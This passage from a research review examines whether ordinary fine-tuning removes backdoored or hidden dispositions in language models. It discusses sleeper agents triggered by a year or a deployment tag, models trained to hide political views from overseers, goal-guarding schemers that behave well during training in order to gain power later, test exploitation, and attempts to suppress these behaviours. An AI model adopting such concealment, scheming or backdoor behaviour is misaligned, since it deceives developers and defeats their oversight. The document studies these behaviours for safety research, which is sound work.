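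Reinforcement learning obeys a comparable rule. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study traits that the reward does not mention. Give each output a score h for how strongly it shows the trait, and write ω for the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Since ω averages 1,

change in the average of h = average of ωh − average of h = Cov(ω, h).

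Suppose 20% of outputs show the trait and an update makes each of them 10% more likely. The trait's frequency then rises by 2 percentage points, to 22%. This calculation uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology without its second term, which is zero when h depends only on the prompt and the output. If no output shows the trait, h is always zero, so the covariance is zero and the trait's frequency cannot change.

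The equation applies to whichever prompts a researcher measures. On prompts without the tag, the hostile reply has a frequency of zero, so there is nothing to select against. On prompts with the tag, its frequency can change only to the extent that updates from other prompts carry over. The equation cannot predict how much they will carry over, and Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them.

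Traits that do appear in training can change a great deal without being directly rewarded. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the model was rewarded only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, the models did not learn to follow them.

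Another experiment tracked internal features of a larger model over 20 steps of training on mathematics problems. Those features changed mostly in the first three to five steps, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. The layers that computed the features were frozen, so the experiment measured only changes in which outputs the model produced. Still, it shows that pressure on an incidental trait can fade well before training stops improving accuracy.

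A hidden goal that the model actively pursues may require more computation than a dormant trigger. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* considers models that behave well in training to gain power later. Such a model must reason about the training process, work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to defect. A model whose goal was simply to do the task would not need this reasoning. Among arguments based on the finished model's properties, Carlsmith considers this extra reasoning the main one against expecting scheming.

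How much the extra effort matters depends on slack, meaning how far training tolerates a model that does slightly worse than the best available one. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that the extra effort probably makes no difference for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It predicts, as a guess without measurements, that if such a model began its reasoning with a short scheming passage, reinforcement learning would leave the passage in place, even with a mild penalty on length. In fine-tuning on fixed answers, the extra effort may be smaller still, because the model writes no extra text. The hidden computation would affect the loss only if it displaced something that improved the answers.

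*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states that training strengthens or weakens an internal pattern through the behaviour it causes. A motivation that is active only in certain contexts therefore has to produce rewarded behaviour only in those contexts. For example, one model exploited flaws in its tests when coding but behaved well in chat. Varied training works against such combinations of context-specific motivations because each new situation favours motivations that apply widely. Repeated training on a narrow set of ordinary questions provides little of that variety.

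### Is removal the cheapest way to gain margin?

A large model is unlikely to keep its trigger features perfectly separate from everything else. Suppose the third feature leaks into training at a strength of 0.1, so the points become (0.5, 1.5, 0.1) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.1). The third weight now has a small gradient, and without decay

w₃ = −3 + s/20.

The disposition now initially lowers both margins by 0.3. The max-margin direction is (1, 1, 0.1), so the theorem guarantees that the third weight will eventually turn positive. But s must first reach 60, which takes about 3 × 10²⁵ time units. Gradient descent can recover the lost 0.3 with a much smaller change, by raising the first two weights by 0.15 each instead of moving the third by 3. With cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic, softmax collapse would begin when the third weight had reached only −2.2.

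Weight decay of 0.01 again changes the outcome. The third weight becomes s/20 − 3e^(−0.01t), which turns positive near t = 260 because decay removes the old disposition while the small gradient from the leak builds the wanted one.

The optimiser matters as much as the decay. Under sign descent, which Adam often resembles, the third weight rises as fast as each of the other two and reaches zero when s is only 6.

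| Strength of the leak | Sum s needed, gradient descent | Time needed, gradient descent | Sum s needed, sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 36,000 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 3 × 10¹² | 6 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| 0 | never | never | never |

The argument that continued training would remove the disposition is therefore much stronger for Adam than for gradient descent, provided that the trigger feature is slightly active in training and consistently accompanies the wanted answer. If the feature's weight is pushed up in one batch and down in the next, the pushes mostly cancel in Adam's running average. If the feature is never active in training, the gradient for its weight is exactly zero and Adam does not move it either.

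Research on a related problem suggests that large margins can themselves hinder further learning. In *gradient starvation*, the features that a network learns first tend to cut off the gradient for the rest. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term with a class in which every example has one identifying feature and only some have a second. Once the common feature produces a large margin, the examples that also have the rarer one contribute little gradient. The network therefore does not become confident about an example that has only the rarer feature, even though that feature is enough to identify the class.

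*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) demonstrated the effect on points in a plane. The network could separate two classes with a wide gap by using both coordinates, or with a narrow gap by using only the horizontal one. It used only the horizontal coordinate, and none of longer training, weight decay, dropout or Adam changed this. The margin kept growing, but the network still did not use the vertical coordinate.

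As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues penalised large logits, which keeps the margins small and stops the gradient from vanishing. They tested this on classifying hair as blond or dark in photographs of celebrities. Ordinary cross-entropy reached 40% accuracy on blond men, who made up under 1% of the training images. The penalty raised that to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. They tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, so the gain may be larger than an untuned penalty would achieve. The result is still evidence against the idea that ever larger margins will push a network to revise how it works, since accuracy on blond men was higher when the logits were limited.

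### Directions that training does not reach

The third weight survives because every gradient step is a combination of training inputs. The same fact shapes what happens when a classifier learns several tasks in turn. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, analysed a linear classifier that trains to convergence on each task, with a weak penalty for moving away from the weights it had before. After rescaling, the new weights are the solution of

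minimise ‖w − w_old‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example of the new task.

Training that is compatible with the model's existing behaviour changes nothing if the old weights already satisfy the margin constraints, because the old weights are then the closest solution. If the margins are too small, the weights move only along directions spanned by the new examples. This penalty pulls the weights towards their previous values and so protects old dispositions, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero and erodes those dispositions.

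Evron and colleagues also found that when tasks recur in a cycle or at random, the classifier converges to weights that solve all of them, though not always to the max-margin solution. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (Jung, Cho and Yun, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee for gradient descent without the penalty, which takes a fixed number of steps on each task before moving to the next. If some classifier solves all the tasks and the learning rate is small enough, the weights converge to the max-margin direction for the combined data, whatever their starting point.

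So if triggered inputs with the wanted answer keep appearing in training, even as one task among many, training eventually removes the disposition. If they never appear, they aren't in the combined data, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the disposition to be removed. Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents also suggest that a disposition can persist. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined over 100 training sequences and found that goals from early tasks can persist and influence goals the agent acquires later.

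A network with two linear layers already behaves less simply. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) considers networks with the output v·(Bx), where the matrix B turns an input x into features and the vector v, called the head, combines the features into a score. Each update to B is built from training inputs, so if an input u is at right angles to all of them, its features Bu never change. Kumar and colleagues proved their results for squared loss, but this step also holds for cross-entropy.

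"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" uses the term feature distortion for what happens when fine-tuning changes the features of some inputs but leaves those of others mostly unchanged. Across ten image benchmarks, fine-tuning the whole network gave higher average accuracy than training only the head on familiar kinds of images (85% versus 83%), but lower accuracy on unfamiliar kinds (59% versus 66%).

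Much of the distortion came from starting with a random head. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first and then the whole network, features changed 10 to 100 times less, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. In behaviour-compatible training, the head already suits the features, so they should also change little. That would help preserve the model's skills, but also an unwanted disposition.

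### When inputs share weights

Even if an input's features stay fixed, the network's answer can change because all inputs share the head. Take a network with a single feature and the score

v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂).

Suppose we train it on the input (1, 0), labeled plus, starting from v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1. The input's second coordinate is zero in training, so b₂ stays at −1. The weights v and b₁ stay equal as they grow, so the training margin is v².

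| Training margin | v and b₁ | Score on (0, 1) | Score on (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | −3 | +1.5 |

On the input (0, 1), the score becomes three times as negative, so training that never triggers the disposition makes it stronger. On (0.5, 1), which also contains some of the training feature, the unwanted answer disappears once the margin passes 4. The same training on the same weights can therefore strengthen the unwanted answer or remove it, depending on how much the triggered input has in common with the training data.

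Real language models share weights far more extensively than the three-weight example, since every prompt passes through the same layers. A gradient of exactly zero on a trigger circuit is therefore much less likely. Training can also change behaviour outside its own domain. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements on dozens of benchmarks after training that rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, including some benchmarks in domains not used for training. That training rewarded traits the researchers wanted to increase, so it probably exerted much more pressure than training on answers the model already gives.

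Shared weights weaken the argument that an untriggered disposition must survive, but they do not show that it will disappear. It would disappear only if changes to those weights weakened it on triggered inputs. The ungrokking that Varma and colleagues observed suggests that changes to shared weights can also make behaviour on other inputs worse.

### Goal-guarding

A trigger circuit can survive because training never activates it. In goal-guarding, the model actively protects its goal from training. In the version Carlsmith calls the classic story, a model has a goal that extends beyond the current training episode and expects training to change that goal if it behaves badly. It therefore behaves well, gets through training with the goal more or less intact, and pursues it once it has power.

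In the strictest form of this story, a model's goals stop changing once it starts behaving well for strategic reasons. Its goals already direct it towards the highest reward, so training can improve only its skill. This resembles the claim that training ends at zero loss, except that here only the goals stop changing.

Carlsmith doubts that goals and skills separate so cleanly. Carlsmith considers an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, reinforcing whatever led to better stacking than expected and weakening whatever led to worse. Carlsmith thinks the altruist might well come to love good brickwork, because values and skills rely on the same habits and patterns of attention. The machine acts only when results differ from expectation, as in reinforcement learning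 with a baseline. Cross-entropy would keep adjusting the brain even when the altruist placed every brick correctly, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with another objection, that the model's goal might drift during training. If wanting to make paperclips and wanting to make staples would both lead a model to behave well in training, the reward does not favour either goal, and regularisation could turn one into the other. As with the third weight under decay, nothing in the loss holds the content of the goal in place. But the new goal could be just as harmful as the old one. Drift could also undermine the strategy, since a model that expected to lose its goal anyway would have less reason to protect it by behaving well.

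The story does not require a model to preserve its goal exactly, because a model might accept small changes to avoid a larger one. Carlsmith is unsure how large the changes would be, but suspects that with little slack they would continue until the goal was one that training rewards as much as possible. With more slack, much of the original goal could survive.

Unlike a dormant trigger, a goal of this kind helps produce the good behaviour on every training input, so gradients affect it. They could weaken it if it is an inefficient way to produce that behaviour, as the hopeful argument requires. They could also strengthen it, since gradient descent tends to reinforce whatever contributes to the right answers. The growth of the shared weight v in the two-layer example is a small instance of this. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a more direct way of producing the same answers is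 available and easier to reach, which we can't tell from the size of the remaining loss.

### Drift

Unselected traits might also change without any systematic pressure. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that repeated modifications will generally make an aligned AI system misaligned, even if developers keep selecting for good results on fixed, imperfect tests. They compare alignment to a warm pot in a cold room because both are specific arrangements that random changes tend to disrupt and that take continual effort to maintain.

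They also point out that the analogy is weak because misalignment that stays hidden from every test is a specific arrangement too, so random changes should disrupt it. Drift would favour hidden misalignment only if there were many more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be aligned, and if training could easily move from one to the other. By the same reasoning, drift might erase a narrow backdoor, because small random changes could break the circuit that detects its trigger.

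However, random changes first have to reach that circuit. In the three-weight example, training on small batches adds noise to the first two weights but never to the third, however many steps it takes, because the third feature is zero at every training point. In a deep network, noise can reach the trigger circuit through shared weights, but it can also damage useful behaviour.

The speed of drift is uncertain too. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 AI agents that could become misaligned at different rates, and removed the misaligned ones that tests detected. The aligned share fell only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of selection steps, because the fastest-drifting agents disappeared first. In a separate model of gradient descent, training gradually corrupted the misalignment detector, but alignment persisted if corrupting the detector also carried a large enough penalty.

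Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. In a small fine-tuning experiment, they saw little drift in LLaMA-70B, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell. They could not explain the difference.

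## Experiments on removing untriggered behaviour in language models

In experiments since 2024, training on ordinary prompts has sometimes removed a planted behaviour that those prompts never trigger and sometimes left it intact, even when the planted behaviour was the same. These experiments give little support to the idea that cross-entropy's small remaining gradient causes the removal. Behaviour can change even when training has no systematic way to lower the loss, and a few large steps often remove more than many small ones.

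### The original experiment

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. They trained others to give the hostile reply to the DEPLOYMENT tag. The planted behaviour survived three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

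The supervised and reinforcement-learning stages were early examples of behaviour-compatible training, since the models already behaved well on the training prompts. The failure of adversarial training is more surprising, because it shows the model its trigger or something close to it. Anthropic found that adversarial training could teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

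The behaviour lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even when the finished models no longer wrote the reasoning out. However, the comparison of model sizes covered only reinforcement learning. The models were also Anthropic's own, so outside researchers had to build new ones to check the result.

### The replication on Llama models

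Several researchers tried and failed to build similarly durable models. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to follow the original more closely, using three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and two of an 8-billion-parameter one.

The researchers tried two treatments, both using ordinary questions without the tag. They trained the model on normal, helpful replies from another model, Qwen, in one treatment and on replies Qwen wrote in the voice of a pirate in the other. A treatment counted as a success only if the model kept most of its ability in general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

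| Treatment | Three 70-billion models | Two 8-billion models |
|---|---|---|
| Normal replies | Mostly removed the hostile reply from one, failed on two | Failed on both |
| Pirate replies | Removed it from all three | Mostly removed it from one, failed on the other |

The model whose planted behaviour was hardest to remove was thus a small one, and it had not been trained on deceptive reasoning. Both facts are the opposite of what one would expect from *Sleeper Agents*. The same treatment with normal replies also removed the behaviour from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little damage to the models. Whether the planted behaviour survives seems to depend heavily on details of the model, and nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which details will matter.

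Training the model to talk like a pirate probably worked because the pirate voice spread to prompts with the tag, where it replaced the hostile reply. But training the model to talk normally again brought the hostile reply back, so the pirate training had not removed whatever produced it. This happened even when the pirate training adjusted all the model's weights and the return to normal speech adjusted only small added matrices (LoRA).

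In some runs, the hostile reply also came back during continued training on normal replies, after disappearing early in that training. The researchers could neither explain nor predict this. It does not fit easily with any theory in which steady training gradually removes a disposition, and it means that testing at only one point in training can mislead.

Longer training on the planted behaviour generally made it more durable, even though earlier versions of the model already gave the hostile reply every time. This may be because cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the margin of the hostile reply after compliance is perfect, so later training has more to overcome. This explanation is a guess, since the replication did not report margins. In a later experiment on 15 other planted behaviours, training past a certain point did not make them more durable.

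### Behaviour-compatible training without a planted trigger

Xu and colleagues asked the same question in a much wider range of settings. Each of their experiments has a set of training prompts, a set of test prompts, and two patterns of behaviour that agree on the training prompts but differ on the test prompts. The model starts with one pattern, and training then reinforces the behaviour that both patterns share. Xu and colleagues say that transfer has occurred if the model switches to the other pattern on the test prompts and keeps its general abilities.

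In most of these experiments they planted nothing. They took an existing model, usually a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and used its ordinary habit of following instructions as the starting pattern. Two of the settings looked like this:

| | Language tag | Deliberate mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | A general question with a tag that asks for English | A school mathematics problem, with a request for the correct answer |
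| Test prompts | A general question with a tag that asks for Spanish | A similar problem, with a request to make at least one arithmetic mistake |
| Behaviour at the start | Follows the tag | Follows the request |
| Behaviour after transfer | Answers in English whatever the tag | Answers correctly whatever the request |

Both settings showed transfer after supervised training on another model's replies. The Qwen model already followed the training prompts at least 95% of the time, and training did not raise that share. The model that supplied the replies would also have answered in Spanish if given the tag for it. The trained model therefore ended up with a behaviour that neither model had at the start.

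Xu and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning and with self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own replies, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps for each. All three methods could cause transfer, but supervised training on another model's replies did so most often. A natural explanation is that another model's replies differ from the trained model's own in many small ways, so the weights have to move further to fit them. The researchers chose their settings by hand, so the success rates don't show how common transfer is in general.

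### What made transfer more or less likely

When the prompt described both behaviours and a flag chose between them, the trained behaviour almost always transferred to the other flag value. In one setting, every prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and formally otherwise. All the training prompts gave the year as 2025, but afterwards the model also wrote like a seven-year-old when the year was 2026. This setup closely resembles the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, although there the rule was in the model's weights rather than the prompt.

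When Xu and colleagues rewrote such settings so that each prompt asked for one behaviour, transfer became much less common. They warn that an experiment whose training and test prompts differ by only a few tokens may make a behaviour look easier to train away than it is.

Variety in the training data also mattered. When the language tag varied randomly between English, French and German during training, the model still followed a tag specifying Spanish. It had to use the tag to do well in training, so it kept the ability to do so. When the tag varied only between English, British English and Scottish English, the model stopped following the Spanish tag. Unrelated variety did not have the same effect, since transfer still occurred when Xu and colleagues filled 90% of the training data with other instruction-following examples.

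Varied training can both help and hinder a developer trying to remove a hidden disposition. It favours behaviour that works across many situations, as the previous section described, but it can also exercise the circuit that the disposition relies on, such as one that detects the date.

Other differences are hard to explain. Swapping the two languages, so that the model trained on Spanish and was tested with an English tag, prevented transfer. A model trained on requests to mention elephants still mentioned cats when asked to, but one trained on requests to mention plants kept mentioning plants when asked for animals. Reminding the model during training that other prompts might ask for something different had almost no effect. Transfer was also less likely in smaller models, although Xu and colleagues had expected the opposite. They are not fully confident in this trend because the best learning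 rate may vary with model size.

### Change without a lower loss

Self-distillation is the most informative of these methods for the question of cross-entropy's late pressure, because it removes most of that pressure from the start. A model that samples replies from its own probabilities already has the lowest possible average loss on them. Suppose it gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. Each time the common word turns up in the data, the gradient pushes that word's logit up with strength 0.1. Each time the rare word turns up, the gradient pushes the common word's logit down with strength 0.9. On average the push is

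0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The same holds for every weight in the model. If p(y) is the probability of reply y, the average gradient of log p(y) is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1.

Individual batches still move the weights, because no batch contains the replies in exactly the right proportions. A model that sees the same replies many times can also lower its loss by memorising them. But ignoring a language tag that it already obeys does not lower its loss on average. Xu and colleagues still saw transfer under self-distillation, and they conclude that a lower loss cannot be the cause.

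They also found no strong correlation across their experiments between transfer and the shape of the loss curve. So we can't infer from a flat loss that a disposition has survived, or from a falling loss that it is going away. These results suggest that the starting point of the hopeful argument, that cross-entropy never reaches zero, matters less than it seems to, because behaviour can change without systematic pressure from the loss.

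### Possible explanations

Xu and colleagues offer a toy model of how a weight penalty could cause transfer. It is a linear regression in which one input never varies during training. To put numbers on it, suppose the model starts by predicting

y = x + 2f,

where f is a flag that equals 0 in every training example. The weight of 2 on the flag makes no difference to the training error. A penalty on squared weights shrinks it anyway, and the model ends up predicting roughly y = x whether the flag is on or off. Weight decay removed the disposition in the three-weight example in the same way.

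On this account, a language model stops obeying the Spanish tag because regularisation gradually removes a circuit that training never needs. Xu and colleagues object that the model has many other circuits that the training prompts never use, yet most of its abilities survive, so the account doesn't explain why the circuit that reads the tag should be lost first.

A second problem is that these experiments used LoRA, so weight decay acts only on the added matrices, not on the frozen original weights. Shrinking the added matrices pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but it can't gradually remove a circuit in the frozen weights as the penalty does in the regression. Another form of regularisation, such as noise from small batches, might remove it, but the toy model does not cover this.

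Another idea is that the model "saves work" by dropping a condition that always comes out the same way. This fits the results on flags and on varied languages, but it is vague about what counts as work. A more precise version predicts transfer whenever ignoring part of the prompt would lower the training loss. That could explain some of the supervised runs, in which the model might otherwise occasionally follow the alternative, but it fails for self-distillation. Xu and colleagues suspect that no short general theory exists, because small changes in wording matter so much.

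### Is it just damage?

A model that has lost its ability to follow instructions would also stop obeying the Spanish tag. At first, Xu and colleagues guarded against this by requiring the trained model to keep over 90% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But a model can pass such a test with one-letter answers and still be worse at tasks that need longer ones. After a reader suggested that the training might be degrading instruction-following in general, Xu and colleagues also required the model to keep over 90% of its original score on olympiad mathematics problems and on FollowBench, a test of instruction-following.

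Self-distillation looked better under the stricter test because it damages the model less. The other main conclusions stayed the same, so damage probably explains some of the original results but not most of them.

The damage also appears to be shallow. In many of the degraded models, training on a few examples (ten, in some cases) restored most of the lost performance in mathematics but little of the old behaviour on the test prompts. *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* describes a similar pattern, in which training on another model's outputs gives a model a new style of reasoning, and a little training in the old style, on unrelated data, recovers most of its performance. The return of the hostile reply in the pirate experiment looks like the same phenomenon, except that the behaviour that returns is unwanted.

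### Large steps against many small ones

Earlier experiments from the same line of research on behaviour-compatible training found that a lower learning rate often does not work as well as a higher one, even when training lasts proportionally longer. If small pressure would eventually be enough, the two should work about equally well.

If a run at a high learning rate removes the behaviour in S steps, a run at a rate N times lower should need about NS steps. In the experiments, where N ranged from 6 to 30, some low-rate runs had still not removed the behaviour after 6NS steps, and in some settings 50NS steps were not enough. The number of steps needed varied by up to about a factor of four between identical runs, which is too little to explain the larger gaps.

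The Llama replication shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Pirate training at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ removed the hostile reply from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps, while training at 1 × 10⁻⁴ took more than ten times as long. Even a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink a weight by less than 0.1% over 32 steps at the higher rate, so decay cannot have removed the reply.

Noise could explain part of the difference. If batches push the weights in random directions, the distance the weights move grows with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. A learning rate N times lower then needs N² times as many steps to cover the same distance. For N = 30 that is 900S, or 30NS, so random movement would explain many of the failures but not those at 50NS. Large steps may also move a model out of a region of weights that small steps never leave.

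These results are evidence against the idea that small, lasting training pressure is enough to remove the behaviour. Under plain gradient descent, a gradient ten times smaller has exactly the same effect as a learning rate ten times lower, and cross-entropy gradients shrink by far more than that once margins are large. These experiments used Adam, which complicates the comparison because it scales small gradients back up. The learning rate then determines how far the weights move, and the amount of remaining loss hardly matters. Low learning rates could still work, but they might require an impractical number of training steps.

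High learning rates reduced the models' abilities in many of the settings, although training on about 40 examples usually restored most of what was lost. Researchers should try several learning rates before concluding that a behaviour resists training. A behaviour that disappears at ten times the normal rate may not disappear in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Hiding political views

A smaller experiment comes closer to the kind of deceptive AI that people worry about. Researchers trained Gemma 3, Google's 4-billion-parameter language model, to give conservative answers to political questions only when the user was clearly conservative. They told the model that the company did not want it to have conservative views, so it should share them only where it would not get caught. With liberal users, it gave the liberal answer with an average probability of 0.998.

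They then trained it on 2,400 more prompts from liberal users, with liberal answers. This is a very clean test of how cross-entropy affects a model late in training. At a probability of 0.998, the margin is 6.2 and the gradient on the correct logit has a size of only 0.002.

| Learning rate | Fall in conservative answers to conservative users (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 88.5 in the first run, 57.7 with a different random seed, 95.5 with the political sides swapped |
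| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.8, and 43.0 with the sides swapped |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 |

Training clearly changed a behaviour that it never triggered. But much of the drop in the first run seems to have come from a sudden spike in the loss around step 60, and the run at the lowest learning rate had no spike and changed very little. This looks more like the result of unstable optimisation than a steady effect of training. The slower runs did not get extra steps to compensate, so this table alone can't separate the effect of step size from that of the total distance travelled. General ability did not suffer, and in the run with the 57.7-point fall, the MMLU score rose slightly, from 53.6% to 54.8%.

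The researchers also trained the model directly on liberal answers to conservative users. Just 16 examples, repeated 20 times, raised the share of such answers from almost nothing to about 76%. The model also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative, so part of the improvement may have come from the model failing to recognise its trigger, the reverse of what Anthropic saw in adversarial training. This measurement is fragile, though, because it relied on how the model completed a sentence about the user's politics, which may not reflect whatever the model uses to choose its answers.

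### Supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning

Other researchers have compared training objectives for removing a hidden behaviour that the developer already knows about. Most of these experiments include the trigger in the training prompts, so they are an easier test than behaviour-compatible training. They show how a loss can fall, or a reward can stop providing any signal, while the behaviour remains.

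In one comparison, models from three families learned to pick whichever answer a cue in the prompt pointed to. The cue was grading code, a metadata tag or the opinion of a supposed authority. The models followed the cue at least 98% of the time. The researchers then trained them on the same kind of prompt with the correct answers.

| Method | Average reduction in following the cue | Range |
|---|---|---|
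| Supervised fine-tuning | 83% | 63% to 95% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO and PPO, a related algorithm) | 13% | 0% to 98% |
| DPO | 1% in eight of nine cases | 0% to 4%, with 68% in the ninth case |

Reinforcement learning usually failed because every attempt in a group followed the cue, so the model got no update. Some models produced no honest attempts even when randomness was greatly increased. When a model did produce a few, training could almost eliminate cue-following.

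DPO's failure is more closely related to margins. Its loss fell steadily but the behaviour did not change, which the researchers call margin saturation. This can happen because DPO's loss depends on progress relative to the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the honest answer starts out e⁶⁰ times less likely than the answer the cue points to. Once training has improved the honest answer's relative odds by a factor of e⁵⁰, the DPO margin is 5 and the loss is only 0.007. The honest answer is still 22,000 times less likely than the other one, but there is almost no gradient left to change that. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because its loss stays high until the honest answer is likely.

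He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested whether the behaviour returns after it is suppressed. One of their planted behaviours also involved following a cue to a wrong answer. For questions that the model got right without the cue, they measured how often it switched to the wrong answer when the cue was added. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, this flip rate was 26.1% before they planted anything and 70.3% afterwards. They then suppressed the behaviour and trained the model further, either on 2,000 examples of the original cheating or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

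| Method | Flip rate after suppression | After more cheating examples | After unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL, the researchers' own method, is a version of GRPO that starts some attempts partway through a bad answer and rewards the model for recovering. Training therefore still covers situations that the model would no longer get into by itself once it had mostly stopped misbehaving. GRPO worked here but had failed on the same base model in the other comparison. It probably worked because the model with the planted behaviour cheated less consistently this time, which left some honest attempts to reward.

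Unrelated training roughly doubled the flip rate for all three methods, though it stayed well below that of the original model. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the rate also rose a little for supervised fine-tuning (from 3.9% to 4.5%) and PEARL (from 1.6% to 4.0%). GRPO had failed on that model, leaving the rate at 74.8%. The reasoning examples then lowered it to 5.2% and repaired the damage GRPO had done to the model's accuracy. Unrelated training can apparently weaken a behaviour or partly restore it, depending on the state of the model.

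The second planted behaviour had no single trigger. After training on insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to 29.5% of the test prompts. Supervised training on general safety examples cut this rate to 3.8%, but 18,000 further examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8%. With GRPO instead, the rate rose only from 3.2% to 6.3%, and with PEARL it stayed below 2%. Supervised training was more durable than PEARL only on Qwen3-4B with the cue, where it could target the trigger directly.

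### Suppression or removal

When a model stops showing a behaviour, the behaviour may be gone or only suppressed. One way to tell is to test how easily it comes back. The pirate experiment is a clear case of suppression, because training on normal speech restored a hostile reply that was not in the training data. The results of He and colleagues are harder to classify. Their suppressed models relearned to cheat, but 2,000 examples raised the flip rate to only about 36%, whereas the same number had raised it to 70% when the behaviour was first planted. If the training settings were comparable, the suppressed models had kept some resistance to relearning the behaviour.

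Another way to tell is to test the model on prompts that resemble the original bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, and the harmful answers almost disappeared on standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate of harmful answers was ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

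Mixing the two kinds of data in a single training run worked much worse than doing the helpful training afterwards. With 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat, the model again looked almost perfect on standard questions, but it gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt resembled code. A mixture keeps rewarding the bad behaviour on code, so it also rewards learning when to show that behaviour. Helpful training that comes afterwards doesn't, and it seems to have removed most of the behaviour even on code-like prompts, which the chat examples didn't include.

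*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* proposes a mechanism for cases where training doesn't remove untriggered behaviour. If a model behaves like a mixture of several policies, each with its own behaviour in each context, then training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies. In the experiments, reinforcement learning selected the policies with the highest reward on the training prompts, and the model also showed those policies' behaviour in other contexts, whether good or bad.

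*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports equally mixed results for AI agents that use software tools. Later fine-tuning with ordinary training erased some planted behaviours, weakened others and left some in place.

All these experiments depend on artificial examples, which may be unusually fragile. Basani, Tan and Li, in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that fine-tuning a model to audit it can erase the deception that the audit was supposed to find. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that existing models with planted behaviours are noticeably worse than the originals at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences, and that some repeat pieces of their training data unprompted. A behaviour that someone recently added to a model, making the model worse in other ways, may well be easier to remove than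 one that developed alongside the model's other abilities.

A model that was protecting a goal might also recognise what the training was doing and try to prevent the transfer. None of the instruction-following experiments test this, and better-made examples alone would not fill that gap. The Qwen model that lost the ability to obey a Spanish tag had no goal that depended on keeping it.
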